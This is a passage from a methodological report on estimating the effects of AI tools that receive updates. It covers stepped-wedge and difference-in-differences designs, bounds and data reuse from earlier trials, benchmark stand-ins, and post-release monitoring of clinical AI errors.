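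Subtracting θ_A from θ_B estimates the effect of the update, but no site in this schedule runs A alongside B, so the estimate again assumes that A's effect would have stayed the same. The model also assumes each version works equally well at every site. Another random term can let the effects vary between sites, and leaving it out when they do vary can make the intervals too narrow.

### A trial of a scribe that the hospital could not freeze

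*A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of a 24-week stepped-wedge trial of Abridge at the University of Wisconsin's clinics. The researchers randomly divided 66 clinicians, rather than whole clinics, into three waves.

Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, report that professional fulfilment before the trial averaged 3.66 on a five-point scale in the first wave and 3.08 in the last, a difference that arose by chance. Comparing those two waves without adjusting for these baselines would have overstated the scribe's benefit by 0.58 points, about four times the 0.14-point effect that the trial estimated. The model therefore included terms for each clinician, period and specialty. The effect on fulfilment did not meet the trial's threshold for significance.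 A burnout score fell by 0.44 points, and clinicians spent 0.36 fewer hours a day on documentation.

The hospital could not control the vendor's updates or count on being told about them, so the team looked for their effects. Every two weeks, it took the latest month of data and measured how time spent on notes, work outside normal hours and use of the scribe had changed from the first fortnight to the second. It compared the changes among clinicians who had the scribe with those among clinicians still waiting for it, and would have investigated a jump that appeared only among users. Once the last wave had started, no clinicians were still waiting, so the team could compare users only with their own past.

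The medical site Consultant360 reports that the trial found no drift in the software's performance. This is limited reassurance, because the same check missed a large problem during a pilot with 20 clinicians. After the hospital simplified its note template and removed an automatic list of diagnoses, the accuracy of diagnostic codes fell from 79% to 35%. Over the four weeks in question, time spent on notes rose by 0.43 hours a day, but the interval (−0.05 to 0.91) included zero, and the other two measures showed no clear change either. A manual review of 797 visits revealed the fault. Accuracy recovered to 80% after the hospital restored the list and gave staff more training. The cause was a local template, so it would not have appeared in a log of the vendor's releases.

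### Staggered adoption that nobody randomised

Most organisations introduce a tool in whatever order is convenient. Analysts can then use difference-in-differences:

effect = change at sites that adopted the tool − change at sites that did not

If errors fall from 20% to 12% at the adopting sites and from 18% to 16% at the others, the estimated effect is −8 − (−2) = −6 points. The two groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes that they would have changed by the same amount without the tool (the parallel trends assumption). This assumption fails if managers give the tool to sites that have just had an unusually bad month, because errors at those sites would tend to fall anyway through regression to the mean.

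When sites adopt a tool at different dates, the traditional analysis is a two-way fixed-effects regression, which has a term for each site, a term for each period and a single term for having the tool. Sutton, Francetic and colleagues (2026), in *Guide to recent advances in difference-in-differences methodology for population health studies*, explain that this regression can mislead when the tool's effect varies. Suppose the tool prevents 2 errors per hundred tasks in a site's first period of use and 6 in its second, as staff learn to use it. Without the tool, the error rate at both sites below would have stayed at 20%.

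| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early site (adopts in period 2) | 20% | 18% | 14% |
| Late site (adopts in period 3) | 20% | 20% | 18% |

The tool helps whenever a site uses it, yet the regression gives an effect of zero because it averages two comparisons. Between periods 1 and 2, errors fall by 2 points at the early site and stay the same at the late one, so the tool appears to reduce errors by 2 points. Between periods 2 and 3, the regression uses the early site as a control for the late one, although the early site already has the tool. Errors fall by 2 points at the late site and by 4 at the early one, so the tool appears to increase errors by 2 points. *Choosing an analytic approach* credits Andrew Goodman-Bacon with showing that the regression always produces a weighted average of such comparisons.

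Randomising the order of adoption does not solve this problem, because the same two sites could occur in a stepped-wedge trial, which randomises that order. *Time-varying treatment effect models in stepped-wedge cluster-randomized trials with multiple interventions* (2025) explains that a model assuming a constant effect estimates a weighted sum of the effects at each length of exposure. *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* (2021) recommends letting the effect change with time since adoption unless there is compelling evidence that it is immediate.

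Several newer estimators avoid using treated sites as controls. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method estimates a separate effect in each period for each group of sites that adopted together, using as controls only sites that have not yet adopted the tool or never do. The analyst then chooses how to weight the results. In the example, the method gives an effect of 2 points in period 2 and no estimate for period 3, when no untreated site remains. With a third site that never adopted the tool and stayed at 20%, it would recover all three effects (2 and 6 points at the early site and 2 points at the late one). Wooldridge's method uses a single regression that estimates a separate effect for each adoption group in each period. All of these methods still require parallel trends.

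### Version, date and experience

If everyone starts on version A in January and moves to version B in April, then from April on every user has both version B and at least three months' experience with the tool. A control group without the tool can remove the time trend in outcomes, but it cannot show whether the tool's effect grew because the software improved or because users got better at using it.

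Staggered starts can help. In the earlier stepped-wedge schedule, suppose that comparisons with the waiting sites give these effects.

| Errors prevented per hundred tasks | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 | 2 (A, new users) | 6 (B, experienced users) |
| Wave 2 | No tool yet | 5 (B, new users) |

Taken alone, Wave 1's rise from 2 to 6 could be due to experience or to the update. Wave 2 starts on B, so comparing the waves in period 3 suggests that experience adds 1 point. Comparing new users of B with new users of A suggests that the update adds 3.

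This division assumes that the waves respond alike, which the random order makes plausible, and that wave 2 has not picked up tips from wave 1. It also assumes that nothing else about period 3 changed how well the tool worked. If the cases in that period happened to be ones that any version handles well, the gain would be wrongly attributed to B. To rule this out, some new users would have to start on A in period 3 while others started on B.

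The effect of an AI tool may change both as users learn after adopting it and as providers release updates on particular dates. Lee (2024), in *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary*, studies effects that depend either on time since adoption or on the calendar date. Averaging over one time scale when the effect depends on the other can produce an estimate with the wrong sign.

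The two-site example shows how an update can disappear from the results. Suppose the tool's effect rises to 6 points in period 3 because both sites receive version B, not because staff learn. The late site's error rate is then 14% instead of 18%, and the two-way regression estimates an effect of 2 points, which is the effect of version A. Both sites have B in period 3, so the regression treats B's extra benefit as part of the time trend.

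Fosset and colleagues suggest using the parametric g-formula for updates that arrive during a trial. It models how patients' conditions and outcomes develop, then simulates what would have happened if the old version had stayed in use. This can adjust for a recorded change, such as sicker patients after the update. But if nobody kept the old version, researchers still have to assume how well it would have worked.

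### An early example in customer service

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) studied 5,172 customer service agents at a large software company. Between autumn 2020 and early 2021, the company introduced an assistant that used GPT-3 to suggest replies during chats. During the study, 1,636 of the agents gained access to it.

Two trainers ran small sessions, and managers sent members of the same team to different sessions to keep the service running. In the average team, the share of agents with access to the tool rose from 5% in October 2020 to 70% in January 2021. Because colleagues in the same office started at different times, the effect of the tool could be separated from differences between offices.

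The managers did not choose agents at random, though. Agents who later got the assistant were already resolving 2.0 chats an hour, compared with 1.7 among those who never got it. A regression with terms for month and location estimated a gain of 0.47 chats an hour. Adding terms for each agent and for months in the job reduced the estimate to 0.30 chats an hour, a 15% gain. Four newer estimators gave similar results, so using agents who already had the assistant as controls probably did not distort the estimate much.

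The researchers also replaced each agent's start date with the date the first person in the team got access, so that managers' choices within teams mattered less. The estimated gain rose to 0.55 chats an hour, so there was no sign that managers had inflated the main result by giving strong agents earlier access.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar effects for early and late adopters, who may have used different versions of the assistant. This suggests that no update greatly changed the results, but a better version could also have offset a smaller benefit among late adopters. The regression had no term for the version, so it could not distinguish these possibilities.

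The researchers used software outages to study the effect of experience on its own. During outages, when the assistant produced no suggestions, agents who had used it were still more productive than before they got it. Part of the gain must therefore have come from what they had learned, whichever version they had used.

### Five health systems and three vendors

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) combined data from five American health systems that introduced AI scribes between June 2023 and August 2025. The sample included 8,581 clinicians, of whom 1,809 adopted a scribe. For every eight hours of scheduled patient care, adoption was associated with 16.0 fewer minutes of documentation (95% interval 13.7 to 18.3) and 13.4 fewer minutes in the records system overall.

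The five health systems used DAX Copilot, Abridge or Ambience, alone or in combination, and each set its own rules for who could have one. At four of them, eligible clinicians chose whether to adopt. The main regression had terms for clinician, month and number of visits, but the paper describes none for vendor or version. The result is therefore a mixed-version effect, averaged over the three products and any updates released in about two years.

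The clinician terms remove lasting differences between people and between hospitals. Changes over time at a single hospital are harder to remove. Mass General Brigham supplied 74% of the clinicians without a scribe but only 21% of those with one, so the shared month terms largely reflect the time trend at that hospital. If another hospital redesigned its records software just as its clinicians adopted scribes, the estimated effect of the scribes could include time saved by the redesign.

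Rotenstein and colleagues repeated the analysis five times, leaving out a different health system each time, and found similar savings in documentation time and total time. Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator also gave similar results. These checks make it unlikely that one health system produced the average savings, but they do not show that the products are equally good. Where a health system used more than one product, comparing clinicians within that system who used different products would have tested this better.

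*Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* surveyed clinicians at six health systems before they started using Abridge and again after 30 days, with no control group. The sites added their own training to the vendor's standard materials. Any difference between sites could come from that training, the staff or the date, and the overall change after 30 days could include a time trend.

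### Local thresholds and prompts

The threshold for acting on a model's output can affect outcomes as much as the model itself. Liu and colleagues give the example of a skin cancer tool that leads to surgery when the estimated probability of cancer exceeds 80%. If another hospital sets the threshold at 60%, its patients will have more surgery even if both hospitals use the same model. The second hospital may have chosen 60% because it has more surgeons, so a simple comparison of the hospitals would confound the effect of the threshold with that of staffing.

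Patients above 80% qualify for surgery at both hospitals and patients below 60% at neither, so the threshold directly affects only those in between. If doctors don't know which threshold is better, a trial can randomise just these patients at both hospitals. If they make up 5% of the total, screening 10,000 patients would provide 500 for the trial, and the other 9,500 would not dilute the result.

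This shortcut is less suitable for alerts that interrupt staff. A lower threshold produces more alerts, which may lead staff to ignore all of them, including those for the highest-risk patients. For these alerts, the team should randomise whole wards, or have each ward alternate between thresholds, so that staff receive every alert produced by the threshold being tested.

Local prompts are harder to compare because each site may have a different one. A team can pick an important feature, such as whether the prompt includes an instruction to list possible diagnoses, and randomise it within each site.

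If sites keep control of their settings, the team can still randomise people at each site to the tool or no tool and estimate a mixed-version effect. That estimate is useful to a hospital that will also choose its own settings, provided its staff, patients and way of choosing are similar. The hospital can't use it to decide which threshold or prompt to choose.

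## Inferring a new version's effect from an earlier trial

A hospital that wants to change its alert threshold may already have some of the evidence it needs if it ran a trial with the old one. For most patients in that trial, the new threshold would have produced the same result, whether an alert or no alert. The same applies when a provider retrains a model after a trial. The team can run the new version on the trial patients' stored records and see where its output differs from what they received. Where the outputs match, the trial already shows roughly how such patients fare.

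Two methods use this idea. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) uses only the old trial to calculate the best and worst results the new version could have. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called BRIDGE, which reuses old records where the versions agree and recruits new patients where they disagree. Both methods need individual patient records, whereas a meta-analysis can combine the summary results of separate trials.

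### Bounds from the old trial alone

Chen and Oberst start from a trial that randomised groups of users, such as hospitals, to different versions of a tool or to no tool. A version takes a patient's characteristics X and produces an output A, such as an alert. It also has an overall level of performance M, such as its accuracy. The patient's outcome is

Y = f(A, X, M, chance)

The formula includes M, the version's performance, because performance affects how much clinicians trust the system. A clinician who has had weeks of false alarms may ignore a correct alert, so the same alert for the same patient can have a different effect if it comes from a less reliable system. Let Y(a, m) be a patient's outcome after output a from a version with performance m. The aim is to estimate the average of Y(a, m) when a and m take the new version's values.

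Three assumptions connect this average to the old data:

- For a given output, better performance does no harm. If two versions raise the same alert for the same patient, the patient does at least as well with the better-performing version.
- One output is neutral, such as giving no alert or leaving the case to a human. Clinicians who receive it act as they would without the tool, so the control group can stand in for a version that always gives the neutral output.
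- The outcome has a known minimum and maximum, such as 0 for death and 1 for survival.

For each kind of patient, the analyst then looks for people in the trial who received the output the new version would give.

| Who received that output in the trial | Lowest possible average outcome | Highest possible average outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Someone, and the output is neutral | Their observed average | Their observed average |
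| Users of a version that performs equally well | Their observed average | Their observed average |
| Only users of worse-performing versions | Their observed average | The maximum |
| Only users of better-performing versions | The minimum | Their observed average |
| Users of both worse and better versions | The average with the worse versions | The average with the better versions |
| Nobody | The minimum | The maximum |

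Averaging each column over all patients gives the lower and upper bounds. Chen and Oberst prove that these are the tightest bounds possible without further assumptions, provided the analyst uses the tested versions closest in performance to the new one.

Suppose the tested tool raised an alert when a patient's risk score exceeded 80. If a new version raises the threshold to 90, the old trial already has data on how patients at every score fare under the new rule. Those above 90 received alerts from the tested tool, and the control group shows what happens to those between 80 and 90 without one. But if the new version lowers the threshold to 60, the trial has no data on how patients between 60 and 80 fare with an alert, because none of them received one. The bounds on the new version's effect then have to allow for anything from all of those patients surviving to none.

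A small gap of this kind can make the bounds useless. In the running example, people make errors in 10% of tasks with version B and 16% without the tool. Suppose version C is released after the trial, performs at least as well as B overall, and gives an untested output in 10% of tasks. If B's error rate is the same for every kind of task, C's error rate could be as high as 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19%, which is worse than having no tool. The bounds could guarantee that C is better than having no tool only if C gave untested outputs in fewer than about 6.7% of tasks.

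### A more accurate model that saves fewer patients

Chen and Oberst illustrate the method with a simulated trial of models that warn clinicians of disease onset. The patients form four equal groups. One group of hospitals has no model, another has Model 1 and a third has Model 2. The developers then produce Models 3 and 4, which nobody has tested. In the table, m is the model's accuracy, so an alert from a model with 50% accuracy raises survival by 5 percentage points through clinicians' trust in the model.

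| Chance of disease | Survival without an alert | Survival with an alert | Tested model that alerts | New model that alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 40% + m/10 | None | Model 3 |
| 70% | 40% | 90% + m/10 | Model 1 | Models 3 and 4 |
| 60% | 30% | 80% + m/10 | Model 2 | Model 4 |
| 50% | 20% | 70% + m/10 | Model 2 | Model 4 |

A model is right when it alerts for someone who develops the disease or does not alert for someone who doesn't. Model 3 is right for 90%, 70%, 40% and 50% of people in the four groups, respectively, which averages 62.5%. Model 4 is right for 10%, 70%, 60% and 50%, which averages 47.5%. A hospital that compared only accuracy would choose Model 3.

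But about 48% of patients survive with Model 3 and 71% with Model 4. Half of Model 3's alerts are for the patients most likely to fall ill, whom clinicians may already be watching closely, so an alert adds little. Model 4 issues alerts for the three groups in which an alert raises survival by at least 50 percentage points.

The old trial is enough to show this. Model 1 has an accuracy of 42.5% and Model 2 of 37.5%, both lower than either new model's, so survival after their alerts gives a lower bound on survival after the new models' alerts.

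| Chance of disease | Possible survival with Model 3 | Possible survival with Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 to 100% | 30% |
| 70% | 94.25 to 100% | 94.25 to 100% |
| 60% | 30% | 83.75 to 100% |
| 50% | 20% | 73.75 to 100% |
| All patients | 36.1 to 62.5% | 70.4 to 82.5% |

These figures leave out sampling error. Chen and Oberst account for it in their simulation of 5,000 patients by widening the intervals slightly. Model 4's worst case is better than both Model 3's best case and the 57% survival with Model 2, the best model in the trial. A hospital that accepted the assumptions could adopt Model 4 without a new trial.

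The result for Model 3 is less clear. The lower bound on its survival rate is 36%, above the 30% survival without any model, so Model 3 would help. But its range includes the survival rates of both tested models, 44% and 57%, so the old trial can't show whether Model 3 would improve on either of them. Most of the uncertainty comes from the group with a 90% chance of disease, in which no patient received an alert.

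### Testing the assumptions

An analyst can use the trial data to disprove two of the assumptions. To test the assumption that better performance does no harm, the analyst compares outcomes by version among patients for whom two tested versions gave the same output. The assumption is false if patients did worse with the better-performing version by more than chance would explain. To test the assumption about the neutral output, the analyst compares patients who received that output from different versions, or from a version and the control group. Any difference beyond chance disproves it. Passing either test gives little support to the assumption, because the tests compare averages among tested versions, while the assumptions cover every patient and every future version.

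Chen and Oberst therefore recommend testing several models at once, with different outputs and different levels of performance. But a trial has to compromise between covering many outputs and testing the assumptions. In their simulation, Models 1 and 2 never alert for the same group. The trial therefore provides evidence on alerts in three of the four groups, but there is no group in which both models alert, so it can check the assumption about neutral outputs but not the one about alerts. A model that alerted for everybody would supply the missing alerts, but clinicians would soon ignore them, so its results would be a poor guide to the effect of alerts they took seriously.

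The assumption about performance is also doubtful in itself. Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), who include Chen and Oberst, argue in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* that it probably fails outside a narrow range of settings, because people follow a trusted tool even when it is wrong. For example, a radiologist who has learned to rely on a good model is more likely to accept its answer on the occasions when it wrongly calls a patient healthy.

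Their replacement assumption has two parts. First, better performance improves outcomes when the output is correct and worsens them when it is wrong. Second, a correct output never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one. The second part narrows the bounds for cases where the old trial has no data. If the new version correctly alerts for a patient whom every tested version missed, the patient should do at least as well as similar patients did without the alert, so the lower bound no longer has to be based on the worst possible outcome.

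Zhang and colleagues tried this on data from an experiment that showed judges a risk score before they set bail. They simulated a trial of a model that raised an alert for 28% of defendants, followed by a retrained model that did so for 46%. The outcome ran from 0 to 1 and combined appearing in court with the cost of requiring bail. The original method gave bounds 0.36 apart, while the new method gave bounds of 0.62 and 0.74, and the true value was 0.73. When the new model instead used a much lower threshold and raised an alert for 80% of defendants, the bounds were 0.70 apart with the original method and 0.33 apart with the new one. The team had to simulate how judges responded to alerts, so the results show how much the assumptions can narrow the bounds but not whether real judges satisfy those assumptions.

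The newer method also requires the correct answer for every patient in the old trial, and the tool must not have influenced that answer. Doctors can often establish later whether a patient had pneumonia on the day of an X-ray. It is much harder to tell whether a sepsis alert was correct if it led to treatment that prevented the sepsis.

### BRIDGE recruits where the versions disagree

BRIDGE collects new data on the patients about whom the old trial provides the least information. Nercessian and colleagues mainly consider models that select high-risk people for an intervention, such as an extra MRI scan for women at high risk of breast cancer. The model flags these people, and the trial randomises them to the intervention or usual care.

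When a new model arrives, the team runs it on the old trial's participants as well as on potential new ones. People whom both models flag are concordant, and people whom only the new model flags are discordant. The team ignores anyone whom only the old model flagged, because the new model would not select them. If c is the concordant share of the people the new model flags, then

effect of the intervention = c × (effect among concordant people) + (1 − c) × (effect among discordant people)

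The data for the first term come from the old trial's intervention and control groups. The team recruits discordant people as in an ordinary trial, and adds concordant people only if the old trial had too few. If the old trial was the same size as the planned one and both models flag the same number of people, the number of new participants falls from N to N × (1 − c).

The saving therefore depends on how often two models flag the same people. Nercessian and colleagues measured this for six pairs of models, counting the top 5% of cases by risk score as high-risk.

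| Field | Older model | Newer model | Share of the newer model's high-risk cases that the older model also flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | AI-Density | Mirai | 2.5% |
| Breast cancer | ImgOnly DL | Mirai | 46.6% |
| Heart disease | SEER | S4-ECG | 14.2% |
| Heart disease | ResNet | S4-ECG | 49.6% |
| Sepsis | LSTM-Full | GRU-Full | 52.3% |
| Sepsis | GRU-Dynamic | GRU-Full | 64.8% |

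Two models that picked cases independently would overlap by 5%, so AI-Density and Mirai overlap less than they would by chance. Developers trained AI-Density to reproduce radiologists' ratings of breast density, while Mirai predicts cancer. SEER and S4-ECG also predict different things from each other. The four pairs of models that predict the same thing overlap by only 47% to 65%. ImgOnly DL is a direct precursor of Mirai from the same team, yet more than half of the women in Mirai's top 5% would not have been in ImgOnly DL's.

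Nercessian and colleagues then simulated a trial of MRI scans for the women whom Mirai flags. They assumed a cancer rate of 2% in this group and a 30% reduction with MRI. An ordinary trial would need 20,392 women for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. After a completed trial of ImgOnly DL, BRIDGE could reuse 9,503 records, or 46.6% of that number. Of these, 1,901 belong to women who had an MRI, so reusing them would save about $2.85 million at $1,500 a scan. If the earlier trial were only half finished, it would supply 4,751 records.

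The bounds from the previous method would be useless here. Among 100,000 women, Mirai would flag 5,000, of whom 2,670 would be new. Without data on what MRI does for those 2,670, the bounds must allow for any number of them, from none to all, getting cancer. That range is far wider than the expected benefit of MRI for all 5,000 women, which is 30 fewer cancers.

BRIDGE has a similar weakness. Data from the new participants alone, about 10,900 women, would have only about a 53% chance of showing the assumed effect, so a positive result would depend heavily on data from women the old model could already find. A hospital deciding whether to replace ImgOnly DL with Mirai needs to know about the women the old model could not find. It should ask for a separate result among discordant women, and a team that expects this question should recruit more of them.

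Luck in the first trial can also bias the second, just as it inflates the total when companies add up the results of updates that tested well. If a team reuses the first trial's records only when that trial succeeded, those records will tend to exaggerate the effect, and the second trial's false positive rate will be higher than stated.

### Changes in patients, care and trust

Reusing records assumes that a concordant patient from the old trial would have had the same care and outcome in the new one. Nercessian and colleagues turn this assumption into a checklist. Both trials should recruit similar people, define and measure the outcome in the same way, and offer the same intervention after a flag. Clinicians should follow the models equally often in both trials, and the models' shared inputs should come from comparable measurements. If the trials differ only in a recorded characteristic,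 such as age, the analyst can compare people of the same age.

A new scanner, a change in the local population, or better prevention could violate these conditions. For example, if more high-risk women now take tamoxifen, which lowers the risk of breast cancer, fewer of them will develop the disease than in the old trial.

BRIDGE handles such a trend better than a method that borrows only non-concurrent controls. Because the reused records include both women who had an MRI and women who did not, a lower cancer rate does not by itself make MRI look effective. But the estimated size of the effect can still be out of date. Suppose the cancer rate without MRI falls from 20 to 15 per thousand and MRI still prevents 30% of cancers. MRI now prevents 4.5 cancers per thousand, but the estimate from the old records is 6. Weighting the old and new patients as in the simulated trial gives 5.2, an overestimate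 of about 16%. Recruiting some concordant people anyway would let the team check for this.

Trust is harder to check in advance because clinicians have not used the new version yet. BRIDGE assumes that the same output leads to the same care whichever model produced it. This is plausible if the trial's protocol offers an MRI to everyone the model flags, but less so if clinicians can dismiss an alert. Chen and Oberst allow trust to vary but assume it follows measured performance. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), however, describes research in which users often kept their trust in a system after an update had made it worse. Such users would follow more bad advice than expected from the new version's accuracy, at least until they noticed the change.

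### Free text almost never repeats

All of these methods begin by finding cases in which two versions gave the same output. This is easy when the output is an alert, but a chatbot's replies rarely match word for word. If each word of a 100-word reply had a 95% chance of matching, independently of the others, the whole reply would match about 0.6% of the time. Nearly every case would then count as untested, and the bounds would stretch almost from the worst possible result to the best.

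Zhang and colleagues suggest sorting continuous outputs, such as risk scores, into a few categories, and a team could try this with text. Penda's AI Consult attaches a green, yellow or red signal to its comments. An analyst could count two red alerts about one visit as the same output, but one might warn of a drug interaction and the other of a missing test. Grouping works only if every reply in a category would have the same effect on the outcome, which is again the condition of treatment variation irrelevance. For medical advice, the categories might have to record the suggested diagnosis, the urgency and the treatment, and each added detail makes matches rarer.

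When a trial involves conversations, the team can send a participant's first message to the new version, but the participant's second message responded to the old version's reply. If the new version asks a different question, nobody knows what the participant would have answered.

Small differences in wording can also matter a great deal. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) describe two people who sent a chatbot very similar accounts of a bleed around the brain. The chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. A program that groups similar replies could likewise put opposite advice in the same group.

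### Benchmark scores as stand-ins

If outputs can't be matched, a team might turn to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that test a model without users. Benchmarks are easy to rerun after every update. To predict an update's effect from them, the team needs to know how much users' outcomes improve for each extra benchmark point, and that this rate will hold for the next version.

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, both working alone and helping people. The test used 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from a standard benchmark. Working alone, GPT-4o scored 25 percentage points higher on average. With users, the gap shrank to 9 points if people went straight to the chatbot, and to 5 if they first tried the question themselves. Each point of difference between the models working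 alone therefore corresponded to 0.36 points in the first group of users and 0.20 in the second, although the models and questions were the same.

The gap narrowed because people often left out part of the question, which hurt the stronger model, and sometimes caught mistakes in the weaker model's reasoning. On individual questions, a model's accuracy without users was also a poor guide to its accuracy with them. The correlation between the two was about 0.45, but would have been about 0.9 if they had differed only by chance. The correlation between a model's accuracy without users and how much users improved on their own answers was about 0.26.

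The medical results are worse. Between August and October 2024, Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of everyday medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care was needed. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

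| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People without a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as people with one, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 76% higher. In 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, more than half of the users gave incomplete information in their first message. The models mentioned a relevant condition in at least about two thirds of conversations, but users often left it out of their final answer. Command R+ scored lowest when tested without users but mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation, though its lead could be due to chance.

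Bean and colleagues also scored the models on 236 questions from medical licensing exams that covered the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the answer right. These models are now old, and newer ones may communicate better, but a benchmark score could not show that because the failures arose in the exchange between the model and its user.

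Better models can help users in some ways and not others. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, managers and data analysts to one of 13 models or to no AI. Each additional year of model progress was associated with an 8% reduction in the time a task took. The regression placed the group without AI at the start of the timeline, so part of that trend may reflect having AI at all rather than having a newer model. Access to AI raised the quality of people's work by about a third of a standard deviation, but newer models raised it no more than older ones did, even though the quality of the models' own work kept improving. Forecasting both speed and quality from benchmark gains would therefore have worked only for speed.

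The relationship between computing power and performance also varies between jobs. In an earlier experiment with 300 professional translators, Merali (2024) found that models trained with ten times as much computing power made the translators 12.3% faster and did raise their grades, by 0.18 standard deviations. A conversion rate estimated from translators would have been wrong for consultants.

### Ratings and simulated users

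Expert ratings are closer to practice because they judge what the tool produced for a real case. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), whose team includes vendor staff, compared seven versions of the clinical tool Hyperscribe this way. Its median score against written marking criteria rose from 84% to 95%. This is good evidence that later versions met the criteria better, but the team would need a different study to learn whether patients benefited.

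The trials in Nigeria and Kenya give reason to doubt ratings of written records. In both, experts who read the records saw clearer improvements than the laboratory tests or the patients' later health showed. A rating can also miss a harm that its criteria do not mention, as *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) warns about AI systems that judge clinical output. If the judge is an AI system, updating it can also shift the scores, as a newer marking system could in a repeat of the Medly trial.

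Making the test more like real use improves its predictions. When Chang and colleagues made each model answer with a single letter, its accuracy differed from its users' accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. Letting the model reply freely reduced the difference to 10 points. They also trained a language model on part of their data to imitate users, which raised the correlation between simulated and real users' accuracy on other questions by more than 20 points.

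Simulated users that haven't been trained on real conversations can be misleading. Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with a language model told to act as a patient. It named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, far more often than real people did, and its results for individual medical problems were unrelated to theirs. Training on real conversations may fix some of this, but those conversations were with earlier versions. A new version that asks more questions or explains itself differently may change how people respond, and a team can find that out only by giving the new version to some real users.

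## Monitoring outcomes after release

Once everyone has a new version, a team has far more data than in a trial, but the data are harder to interpret. There is usually no control group, so an analyst can compare users only with earlier users, which mixes the effect of the update with anything else that changed over time. Outcomes such as readmissions or exam marks arrive weeks later, sometimes after the next update. Incident reports are incomplete, because staff may not notice an error, connect it with the AI or have time to report it.

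Fosset and colleagues distinguish between monitoring a system's performance, such as the accuracy of its predictions, and monitoring what happens to patients. Neither can replace the other. A model can stay accurate while staff stop acting on its alerts, or become less accurate without harming patients because staff ignore the wrong alerts.

An incident report is most useful if it identifies the version involved. If it names only the product, an analyst has to work out the version from the time of the incident and the site's version log. Ko and colleagues found that even published trials often omit version details, and incident reports by busy staff are unlikely to be more complete.

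### From a suspected harm to a finding about a version

Suppose the provider in the running example releases version C on 1 June to sites that handle two thirds of all tasks, while the other sites stay on version B. Staff report 18 serious errors in May and 36 in June, so serious errors appear to have doubled.

The team first counts the tasks people did with the tool, which came to 30,000 in May and 45,000 in June. The rate of reports therefore rose from 6 to 8 per 10,000 tasks, an increase of a third.

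Next, the team matches each error to the version in use at the time of the task. Six of the June reports concern tasks from May, six of the May reports concern tasks from April, and staff don't find nine of the June errors until July. To treat both months alike, the team counts only errors that staff found within 14 days of the task, which gives 18 for May and 39 for June. It then separates the sites that received version C from those still waiting for it.

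| | May | June |
|---|---|---|
| Sites updated on 1 June | 12 errors in 20,000 tasks with B (6 per 10,000) | 27 in 30,000 with C (9 per 10,000) |
| Sites not yet updated | 6 in 10,000 with B (6 per 10,000) | 12 in 15,000 with B (8 per 10,000) |

Errors rose by 3 per 10,000 tasks at the updated sites and by 2 at the others, so the update may account for only 1 of the 3 additional errors. Even that is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the difference between the two groups in June runs from about 5 fewer errors per 10,000 tasks with C to about 7 more. If the provider let sites volunteer for the update, the groups may also have differed in other ways.

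The team then looks for whatever raised the number of reported errors at every site. The cause could be harder cases, new staff or better reporting. For example, *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* (Pennic, 2026) describes an August 2026 request for such reports from ECRI, a nonprofit that works on healthcare safety. A successful appeal of this kind would increase the number of reports even if the number of errors stayed the same.

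The team can also run B and C on the stored inputs from the 27 tasks that went wrong with C. If both versions give the same output in nearly every case, a change in output is unlikely to be the cause, but C may still have contributed if staff trusted it more or misread its new interface.

If C still looks suspicious, the team can reverse the update. Returning every site to B is sensible if the possible harm is serious, but a later fall in errors would be weak evidence against C, because regression to the mean could also cause it. Returning a randomly chosen half of the updated sites gives a fair comparison. With a background rate of 8 errors per 10,000 tasks, the team would need about 29,000 tasks per group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, and about 1.3 million per group for the same chance of detecting a rise from 8 to 9. Randomising whole sites rather than individual tasks would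 increase both numbers.

Fosset and colleagues recommend setting the thresholds for action in advance and choosing the follow-up according to the question. If staff may not have followed the procedure, an audit is enough. If the question is whether a corrected model still helps patients, they suggest a trial that measures both its accuracy and patient outcomes. If a major failure or a new disease definition puts the tool's basic benefit in doubt, they would pause its use until a full trial is complete.

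In one hypothetical example, a sepsis model becomes less accurate for patients aged 70 and over. The hospital turns off alerts for that group and finds that a workflow change has altered the timing of the model's inputs. Engineers recalibrate the model, run it silently for seven days and then restore the alerts. The silent run can show that the predictions are accurate again, but not that staff respond to them well.

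Someone also needs the authority to act. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI's president, Marcus Schabacker, urged hospitals to decide who has that authority before introducing a tool. The article distinguishes between overriding the tool in one case, suspending it across a unit, and bringing it back into use.

### Control charts

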